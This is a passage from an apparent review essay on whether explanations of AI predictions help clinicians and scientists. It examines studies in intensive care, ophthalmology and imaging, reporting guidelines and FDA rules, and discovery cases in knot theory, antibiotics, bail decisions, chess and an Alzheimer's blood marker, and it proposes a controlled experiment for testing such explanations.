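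In the other study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients taken from old records. They had no AI for the first patient and a written AI recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart, and for the fourth, a ranking of five possible treatments that showed how often clinicians had chosen each one. The researchers picked moments when the AI disagreed with what most clinicians had done.

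The clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with the recommendation alone (95% interval 0.24 to 1.43). They also reported that the AI increased their confidence more with the chart. But explanations did not appear to affect how often they followed the recommendation. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, so some of the rise in ratings may have come from getting used to the system.

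Clinicians who were asked to think aloud responded to the AI's advice in four ways. Some ignored it every time, some accepted part of it every time, and others accepted or rejected each recommendation whole. A fourth group negotiated, for example by giving the fluid that the AI recommended but postponing the vasopressor. A count of accepted recommendations would miss these differences, so researchers studying treatment advice should record each part of the decision separately, along with its timing.

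Neither feature list explained why the AI recommended a particular dose. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, the SHAP chart showed which measurements had put the patient in one of the 750 groups. Nagendran and colleagues listed the measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. Either list would have told a doctor little about why the AI recommended a vasopressor over more fluid, so the results are weak evidence about explanations that give the reasons for a treatment recommendation.

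### Time and workload

Even an explanation that improves decisions may not be worth having if it takes too long to read. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* measured both time and effort in a study of AICare, a system that several Chinese hospitals already use. AICare charts a patient's changing risk, lists the most influential test results and adds a summary written by a language model. In the study, 13 participants from kidney departments judged whether dialysis patients would die within a year, and three obstetricians judged the risk of premature birth. Most participants were doctors, but some were nurses or medical students.

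Although AICare was in daily use, the experiment used old records. Each participant assessed five patients with AICare and five with a plain digital summary of the same data, in varying order. The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, effort, frustration and similar burdens.

| | With AICare | Without | Participants | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
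| Time per patient | 118 seconds | 113 seconds | 12 | 0.774 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 41.6 | 47.5 | 16 | 0.023 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.29 | 16 | 0.018 |
| Accuracy | 72.5% | 62.5% | 8 | 0.619 |

Participants found the work easier and felt surer of their answers, but they were not clearly faster or more accurate. The effect may have differed between senior and junior staff. Seniors took longer with AICare (132 seconds, compared with 114 without it), and screen recordings showed them inspecting individual points on the risk chart more than three times as often as juniors did. Juniors were faster with it (75 seconds compared with 111) but less accurate, with 9 right answers out of 15 instead of 11. This could be an early sign of over-reliance or just chance, since only three juniors contributed to each of these results.

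The study can't show which part of AICare reduced the workload, because the comparison version had no predictions, explanations or interactive charts. Graphing each patient's blood tests might have saved as much effort without AI. A version with the same graphs and predictions but no explanations would have separated these possibilities.

Doctors could sometimes see errors in the explanations. A chief physician noticed that the written summary had flagged a digestive disease when the record showed none, and took this as a reason not to trust the conclusion. Such checks take time, so a senior doctor who works more slowly may be using the system well. Researchers should report how long doctors take alongside how accurate they are when the system is right and when it is wrong, because measuring speed alone favors doctors who accept every prediction.

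Ophthalmologists also have little time per patient. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how explanations affect their efficiency, diagnostic accuracy, opinions and workflow. Measuring these outcomes together is a good model for other specialties, since time saved is hard to judge without knowing how diagnosis was affected.

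In a related study, *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 87 optometrists on deciding which patients to send to a glaucoma specialist. The optometrists were right 51% of the time alone and 60% with AI, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. Explanations did not improve performance. They drew the optometrists' referrals closer to the AI's, and explanations generated after the prediction also increased over-reliance on wrong advice. The 2024 preprint's title began *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*. A reader who saw only that title, or only the comparison between optometrists with and without AI, could easily credit the explanations with a gain that came from the predictions.

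### Why counting positive studies misleads

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which healthcare professionals evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Thirty-four directly measured the effect on clinical decisions. Of these, 23 reported a positive effect, six mixed effects, four no effect and one a negative effect. This does not necessarily mean that explanations help two times out of three.

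The review counted studies as positive whether they compared explanations with predictions alone or with no AI. In one of its examples, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the 6.0-point gain, and the 0.8 points added with the heat map were not significant. The study therefore shows a benefit from the explained system only when the baseline is no AI. The reviewers acknowledge this when they discuss heat maps, and add that 31% of the decisions neurosurgeons changed after seeing the explanation were changes for the worse.

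A count also gives every study equal weight. The median study in the review had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies at low risk of bias. A study of four radiologists counted as much as the one with 35 neurosurgeons. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis avoided this problem by averaging effect sizes.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* included only studies with at least 30 participants, and its results are less favourable. Of 13 studies on explanations and clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. The two reviews cover different specialties and define explanations differently, so study size may not explain the whole difference.

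*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent count. It included 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, of which 121 (86%) reported positive findings. A positive finding could be better accuracy, less time or users liking the system. Only 87 studies compared people working with and without AI, and 76 of those were positive. The other 45 positive results came from studies without that comparison. Strong and colleagues warn against treating the 86% as an estimate of how well the collaboration works.

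Their figures on explanations show another difficulty. Of 53 studies that dealt with explanations or communicating uncertainty, 38 reported benefits, and 22 showed that the format mattered, with some styles increasing mental effort or over-reliance. These add up to 60, so at least seven studies are in both groups. An explanation that helps when the AI is right and misleads when it is wrong could count as evidence for or against explanations.

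Ud Din and colleagues also ask which kinds of explanation work best, and favour similar cases and counterfactuals over heat maps. Their strongest evidence is a randomised experiment in which 118 people preferred counterfactuals to two kinds of heat map and trusted them more. But those people were not medical experts, and trust and satisfaction are poor substitutes for correct diagnoses. That counterfactuals work better than heat maps is a reasonable hypothesis to test in a clinical trial.

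Neither these reviews nor the studies described so far include a trial that randomised clinicians or patients in live care to the same predictions with and without explanations. Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 and found no randomised controlled trials of explanations in clinical imaging. The reviews could have missed a trial outside imaging or a very recent one. As far as the published evidence goes, nobody has shown that adding an explanation to an AI's prediction improves patients' health.

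### Reporting guidelines and US rules

DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is one of two guidelines on what researchers should report when they test AI in care. It covers small, early live studies. Researchers should describe the intended use, the patients and users, how users learned the system, and how it fitted into their work. They should also report errors and harms, any changes to the software during the study, and how easy people found it to use. Another item is especially useful for studying explanations, as it asks how often users agreed with the AI, and when and why they departed from its advice.

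CONSORT-AI (2020) extends the standard reporting checklist for randomised trials. Researchers have to state which version of the algorithm they used, how they obtained and selected its input data, and how they handled poor or missing data. They also have to describe what skills users needed, what output users saw and how it contributed to decisions, and report any analysis of the AI's errors. Readers can then tell whether clinicians saw an explanation. But these rules cover reporting, not trial design, and neither guideline requires a prediction-only group, so a trial can follow CONSORT-AI completely without measuring what its explanations added.

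In the United States, explanations can affect whether software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a device. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it. In its guidance on this law, updated in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, the inputs it needs, and the data and evidence behind it. The FDA also recommends that they explain in plain language how the algorithm reaches its recommendations, and point out relevant information that is missing for the patient.

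This is broader than a heat map or a list of SHAP scores, and in some ways more useful. For example, a doctor who learns that a model's developers never tested it on children has good reason to doubt its advice about a child. Software that analyses medical images falls outside the exemption, so adding a heat map would not exempt it. The FDA also considers urgency, because a clinician who must act within minutes may have no time to review anything.

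The condition concerns what clinicians are able to review, and doesn't require evidence that they review it or catch mistakes when they do. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, a biased model made clinicians less accurate, and most of that loss remained when they had heat maps to review. For software that does count as a device, the FDA has published principles on transparency, and Strong and colleagues note that one of them focuses on the performance of the human-AI team. A developer could follow that principle by comparing clinicians with and without the whole product, which again wouldn't show how much the explanation contributed.

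## Testing whether explanations lead to scientific discoveries

Doctors use an explanation to judge a prediction about one patient, while scientists often want to learn from the model itself. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, cite a study in which an algorithm predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays better than clinicians could. The X-rays apparently show defects that medicine doesn't yet understand. The researchers could not isolate these defects, though an explanation of the algorithm might have helped.

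To credit an explanation with a discovery, researchers need evidence for each link in a chain:

- Prediction: the model predicts well on new data.
- Hypothesis: the explanation suggests something about the world that people can understand and test.
- Novelty: specialists didn't already know it.
- Confirmation: an experiment, a proof or independent data supports it.
- Added value: researchers would not have found it as easily without the explanation.

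### A relation between two descriptions of a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by their invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop is bent. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) suspected an undiscovered relation between the two kinds.

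They trained a neural network to predict one algebraic invariant, a whole number called the signature, from a knot's geometric measurements. The network was right on 78% of new knots, compared with 25% expected by chance, and was never off by more than 2. This was good evidence that the signature and the geometric measurements were related, but it didn't show how.

The researchers then scored each measurement by how sensitive the network was to it:

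importance of measurement i = average over all knots of |∂L / ∂xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the measurement and L is the network's error, so a high score means that a small change in the measurement changes the error a lot. The three numbers that stood out were the two parts of a complex number μ and a single number λ, which together describe the shape of the space close to the knot. A new network that used only these three was as accurate as the first.

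Mathematicians on the team had to work out how the numbers fit together. They defined a new quantity, the natural slope, as the real part of λ/μ. A straight-line fit to the slope alone also predicted 78% of signatures. They then conjectured that for every hyperbolic knot, a class that includes most knots,

|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Several large datasets supported this, but it was false. The team found counterexamples among knots that they had built from braids specifically to disprove it. They went on to prove a different version:

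|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The injectivity radius is another geometric measurement, and it had also scored highly for importance.

The failed conjecture matters for other sciences because they can't prove their hypotheses as mathematicians can. A hypothesis that fits millions of ordinary cases can still fail on unusual ones, so researchers should look for cases where it is likely to fail.

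The proof confirms the result, which was new to specialists. The added value of the importance scores is less clear. Davies and colleagues find it surprising that mathematicians had overlooked such a simple relation in a well-studied area, which suggests that it was hard to find. But the network's accuracy may have helped more than the scores, by showing that there was a relation to look for. Someone who knew only that could have searched for the relevant measurements by adding them to a model one at a time, keeping the best at each step. With 20 measurements, finding three this way takes only 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 small models. The time the scores saved the mathematicians may therefore have been anywhere from an afternoon to months.

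The paper's other result concerns a 40-year-old conjecture about symmetry, which says that certain polynomials can be calculated from certain large graphs. Some types of connection in the graphs had high importance scores more often than expected, and this happened again when the researchers retrained the network ten times. The pattern led them to a way of splitting each graph in two, and they proved that the polynomial can be calculated from the two pieces. They also conjectured that a family of similar splits would work. If true, this would settle the original conjecture. They had checked it on about three million cases but had not proved it when the paper came out.

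### Chemical structures behind predicted antibiotics

Felix Wong and colleagues (2023) looked for new antibiotics against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and wound infections. They measured how well about 39,000 compounds killed the bacterium and how toxic each was to human cells, then trained neural networks to predict both properties for about 12 million others.

They used an algorithm to find each promising compound's rationale, the part of the molecule responsible for its high predicted activity. Compounds that shared a rationale formed a possible structural class. Each rationale provides a testable hypothesis that other molecules containing the same part should also kill the bacterium.

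The researchers tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that active compounds were more common in the classes identified from the rationales. One class worked against strains resistant to the antibiotics methicillin and vancomycin, and bacteria did not readily become resistant to it. It also reduced the number of bacteria in mice with skin and thigh infections.

This confirmation is strong because flaws in the network's training data can't affect how living bacteria and mice respond to the compounds. The compounds must still be shown to be safe and effective in people. The rationales mark only which part of a molecule matters, not how the molecule kills bacteria. In separate experiments, the researchers found evidence that the compounds disrupt the electrochemical gradient across the bacterium's membrane.

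The enrichment is some evidence that the rationales add value, but a comparison with predictions alone would be stronger evidence. Without the rationales, chemists could have bought and tested the compounds with the highest predicted activity, then noticed what the successful ones had in common. To test whether the rationales improve on this, researchers could pair compounds with equal predicted activity, one with a shared rationale and one without, and compare how many in each group work. A similar comparison could include compounds that merely resemble known antibiotics.

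### Facial features and judges' decisions

Ludwig and Mullainathan studied how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whether to jail defendants before trial. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or reoffend. An algorithm given only the defendant's mugshot accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants the algorithm rated most likely to be jailed and the quarter it rated least likely, compared with only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes.

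The algorithm predicts judges' decisions, and the researchers don't claim that a face reveals how a defendant will behave. The predictions were also far from perfect. Given one defendant whom a judge jailed and one whom a judge released, the algorithm would rate the jailed defendant as more likely to be jailed about 62.5% of the time.

To find out what the algorithm had detected, the researchers used counterfactual explanations. They altered each photograph until the predicted chance of detention was much higher or lower, which produced pairs of artificial faces that otherwise looked as similar as possible. Real photographs would have been harder to learn from, because any two people differ in many ways unrelated to detention.

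The researchers worried that people might see whatever they expected in the faces, as they do with the ink blots in a Rorschach test. Instead of interpreting the pairs themselves, they showed them to online workers and paid the workers for correctly guessing which face the algorithm had rated more likely to be detained. The workers' accuracy began only modestly above chance but reached nearly 70% with feedback. When they then described the difference in words, more than 30% mentioned how well groomed the person looked, according to Bocconi University.

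Another group of workers rated the original photographs for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the algorithm's predictions. The researchers then made new pairs that differed in predicted detention but not in grooming. This time, workers consistently said the difference was how heavy the face was.

Both features also predicted judges' decisions. The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the worst-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for those with the heaviest faces than for those with the lightest. Judges were still more likely to release defendants who looked well groomed or heavy-faced after adjustment for demographics and for facial features known from earlier research.

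The checks for novelty are unusually thorough. Age, sex, race, skin colour and four traits from psychology, such as how trustworthy a face looks, together explained only 22.3% of the variation in the algorithm's predictions. The algorithm also stayed highly predictive after adjustment for lay people's guesses about whom a judge would jail. Because "judges favour tidy people" sounds obvious in hindsight, it was also important to ask people who work in the courts whether they already knew about the two features. Even staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society did not.

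The confirming evidence is weaker. The court records show a correlation, and judges may be responding to something else correlated with grooming, although Ludwig and Mullainathan found no sign that grooming stands in for drug use, mental health or wealth. They also ran an experiment in which lay people played the judge and saw randomly altered faces. Participants were more likely to detain defendants who looked less well groomed or less heavy-faced. This supports a causal effect on lay people, but Ludwig and Mullainathan say that establishing one for judges was beyond the scope of their paper.

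Using independent workers answers only part of the Rorschach objection. Their agreement shows that the pairs have something visible in common, but people might mention grooming when they compare almost any two police photographs. Researchers could add two more groups of workers. One would see real photographs with high and low predictions, which would test whether altering the faces helps. The other would see faces altered in ways unrelated to detention, like the placebic explanations described earlier. If workers in that group also named grooming, the algorithm would deserve less credit.

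### Chess concepts and a missing control group

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people ideas that only a machine knew. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Before each move, it explores possible continuations. The researchers looked for directions in the network's activations that separated the continuation it preferred from worse ones. For each concept, they searched for the simplest vector v that satisfied

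v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activations along the preferred line and z⁻ its activations along a worse one.

Most of these vectors were useless, so the researchers filtered them. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one, trained it on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped. This stage removed 97.6% of candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns in human games could describe them about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

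Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each studied three or four concepts that the others did not. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing the solutions | After |
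|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. With eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02 at best), but the evidence against chance is much weaker than the reported standard error implies. A simple test that compares only the number of rises and falls gives p = 0.11.

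Even if the improvement is real, the grandmasters may not have learned the concepts. By the end, they had seen a dozen or more of AlphaZero's solutions, many of them strange. In one, a quiet bishop move provoked a small weakness and later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. A player who sees several such solutions may start looking for odd moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that top players already search for surprising ideas and so are harder to influence this way. That is plausible, but they had no control group to test it.

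As a control, the researchers trained the AI student on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead of positions that illustrated a concept, and it improved significantly less. No grandmaster studied random positions, so the human results don't show whether the grandmasters improved by learning a concept or by getting used to AlphaZero's style.

A control would have needed few new materials. Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, the researchers could also have tested every player on another player's concepts. If grandmaster 1 had improved as much on grandmaster 2's concepts as on their own, the gain would have come from general exposure. By the same formula as for clinical trials, detecting a difference between 25% and 47% takes about 75 puzzles in each condition, or roughly six grandmasters who each solve 12 or 13 of both kinds. If general exposure accounted for half of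 the gain, the experiment would need four times as many puzzles and players. Recruiting that many grandmasters would be hard, but strong amateurs could also take part.

The study also counted a puzzle as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the test is close to forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output. AlphaZero's moves are usually excellent, so matching them more often should make someone a better player, but the study didn't measure players' results in games.

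The grandmasters called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural", which is evidence that the ideas were novel. However, neither the grandmasters nor the researchers could fully put the concepts into words. Schut and colleagues describe one as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and defensive goals, which could apply to many chess plans. Without a clear statement of the idea, other players can't test it or apply it to new situations. This is why Ludwig and Mullainathan require hypotheses to be interpretable.

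### A blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, the AI company Goodfire described what it had found inside Pleiades, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente built the model and trained it on DNA sequences and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Pleiades has seven billion parameters, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet.

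Pleiades detected Alzheimer's well, but Prima Mente couldn't run laboratory tests on every signal the model might have been using. Goodfire therefore examined the model's internals and concluded that patterns in the length of the DNA fragments dominated its decisions. The companies tested this hypothesis without Pleiades by training a simple model on fragment lengths alone. It achieved an AUROC of 0.78, which means it would score a randomly chosen person with Alzheimer's higher than a randomly chosen person without it 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

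Goodfire called this a pilot study. *Life Sciences*, Goodfire's overview of its work, adds that the simple model also works in an independent cohort and describes the finding as the first major one in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). Goodfire sells interpretability tools and Prima Mente is its customer, so both companies benefit from that description.

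The independent cohort is the most important part of the evidence, and its value depends on how the two companies chose it. Fragment lengths can change if a blood sample waits too long before processing, because white blood cells break down and release longer pieces of DNA. If a memory clinic collected the patients' blood and another site collected the healthy volunteers', a model could learn to tell the sites apart instead of detecting the disease. A second cohort collected the same way would seem to confirm the result. A convincing test would recruit people who came to the same clinics with memory problems, before anyone knew who had Alzheimer's, and handle every sample the same way.

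Only the link with Alzheimer's is new, because researchers had already used fragment lengths in experimental blood tests for cancer. That earlier work also makes it doubtful that the model added much. Fragment length is one of the first things a specialist would measure in such a sample, and they could compare it between patients and healthy people without a seven-billion-parameter model.

The finding also doesn't show why fragment length is linked to Alzheimer's. According to GEN's earlier report, Pleiades uses the type of cell each fragment came from, such as a neuron or immune cell, to predict the disease. Different types of cell cut their DNA differently as they die, so fragment length may be a rough guide to which cells are dying. Researchers could test this by checking whether length still predicts the disease among fragments from a single cell type.

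Goodfire's other main result in biology is a set of predictions about which genetic variants cause disease. The company reports state-of-the-art performance on 839,000 variants from the public database ClinVar, and has published interpretable predictions for all 4.2 million variants there. These could suggest mechanisms for many diseases, but accurate predictions don't show that the suggested mechanisms are right, so each would need its own experiment.

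| Case | Novelty | Confirmation | Added value of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knots (Davies and colleagues) | New to specialists | Proof, after a failed conjecture | Not measured |
| Antibiotics (Wong) | New structural class | Laboratory tests and mice | Some evidence, from the enrichment |
| Judges (Ludwig and Mullainathan) | Checked against known factors, lay guesses and practitioners | Correlation, plus an experiment on lay people | Some evidence, since practitioners had missed the features |
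| Chess (Schut and colleagues) | A numerical score and players' comments | Better scores, with no control group | Not measured |
| Alzheimer's (Goodfire) | Known in cancer, new for Alzheimer's | Simple model, reportedly also in a second cohort | Not measured |

### The failures that nobody publishes

These cases became well known because they worked. Suppose that 40 teams each explain a model and test one hypothesis, and that 10% of the hypotheses are true. Four teams succeed and publish, and the other 36 move on, so readers see only the successes. The published record would look the same if the teams had tested guesses from a colleague instead and 10% of those had been true.

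Selection also happens within a project. Davies and colleagues describe their method as a cycle that mathematicians may have to repeat several times before they reach a good conjecture. They present two successes but don't say how many problems the method failed on. Their theorems are true however many attempts came before them, but without that number another mathematician can't use the paper to estimate the chance that the method will work on a new problem.

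In biology, a finding selected from many tests can be false. If a researcher tests 100 internal features of a model against a disease at the usual 5% threshold, they can expect five to pass by chance even if none is related to the disease. Testing those five on an independent cohort at the same threshold leaves an average of 0.25 false findings, provided that the researcher fixes the list beforehand and doesn't go back for more candidates if all five fail.

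Some of the papers report what didn't work. Schut and colleagues give the number of concepts on which grandmasters did no better or did worse, and Wong and colleagues say how many compounds they tested. Researchers could go further by registering each project before they look at any explanations, then reporting every hypothesis they tested.

### Why a true hypothesis doesn't prove the explanation faithful

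A confirmed discovery does not prove that the explanation correctly described the model. An experiment on bacteria can confirm a claim about bacteria even if the network reached its predictions in some other way. The medical students who learned to look for sun damage around skin lesions made better diagnoses, and their improvement did not depend on whether the network had used sun damage too.

Even random explanations would sometimes lead to discoveries. Suppose that 3 of 20 measurements truly affect an outcome, and that a broken explanation tool picks three measurements at random. The chance that it includes at least one of the real ones is

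1 − (17 × 16 × 15) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 0.40

So 40% of teams using the broken tool could confirm a hypothesis and credit the tool. The figure would be higher in a field where many factors have an effect, such as research into the causes of a common disease.

In the knot study, the second network showed that three measurements were enough to predict the signature. This doesn't prove that the first network relied on them, because it could have used other measurements that carry the same information. Goodfire's simple model likewise shows that fragment lengths contain information about Alzheimer's, but not whether Pleiades relies on them. To find out, researchers could give Pleiades fragments trimmed to a standard length and see whether its predictions get worse.

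A false hypothesis doesn't prove that an explanation was unfaithful, either. If a model has learned to recognise the clinic that took the blood, a faithful explanation will point to a difference between clinics, and a researcher may mistake it for a sign of disease. Scientists who only want new hypotheses can accept some unfaithful explanations, as long as enough of the hypotheses turn out to be true. An experiment can test whether explanations are a better source of hypotheses than the alternatives.

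### A fair comparison

With the Alzheimer's blood test, for example, researchers would recruit specialists in DNA from blood who haven't heard of the fragment-length result, and randomly assign them to groups. Everyone would get the same samples, working hours and software, and would submit a ranked list of ten hypotheses.

| Source of hypotheses | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Experts with explanations | The data, the model's predictions and the explanations |
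| Experts with predictions only | The data and the model's predictions |
| Experts alone | The data |
| Simple statistical baseline | The data, with a script that ranks standard measurements by how well each separates patients from healthy people |

The prediction-only group matters because, as in the knot study, knowing that a relation exists may be most of the help people need to make the discovery. A fifth group could receive explanations from a model trained on shuffled diagnoses, to show how much of the benefit comes from simply having something to think about.

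An editor would rewrite the hypotheses in one style, since a phrase like "feature 4,102" would reveal where a hypothesis came from. Specialists who don't know the source would then search the literature for each hypothesis and estimate the probability p that it is true. Surprising discoveries can then be rewarded using a common measure of surprise, log₂(1/p). A confirmed hypothesis scores 0.15 if the specialists considered it 90% likely and 4.3 if they considered it 5% likely. The score has to count only confirmed hypotheses, and researchers should report the failures beside it. Otherwise, a group could do well by submitting wild guesses.

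A laboratory would test every hypothesis in the same way, on new samples and without knowing where it came from. Testing only the most promising ones would let the judges' preferences influence the result again. The main result would be the number of new, confirmed hypotheses for a given total cost. That cost should include the specialists' time, producing the explanations and, if the model was built just for the search, training it. Explanations that double the success rate would still produce fewer confirmed hypotheses than the baseline if the same money could pay for three times as many tests of the baseline's suggestions.

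Such an experiment would have to be large. If 10% of hypotheses from experts alone are true, and 20% of those from experts with explanations, then detecting the difference takes

2.8² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 196 hypotheses per group

and more if hypotheses from the same person tend to succeed or fail together. With ten hypotheses each, that is about 20 specialists per group. If explanations tripled the success rate to 30%, 59 hypotheses per group would be enough.

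The best place to start is therefore where tests are cheap. Trials in mice are far too expensive for hundreds of hypotheses, but laboratories can test compounds on bacteria in bulk, and the 283 compounds in the antibiotic study are more than one group would need. Stored blood samples are also suitable, because a laboratory can measure many markers in each one. If the simple script ranked fragment length near the top of its list, researchers would know that they hadn't needed to look inside the model, at least for this marker.
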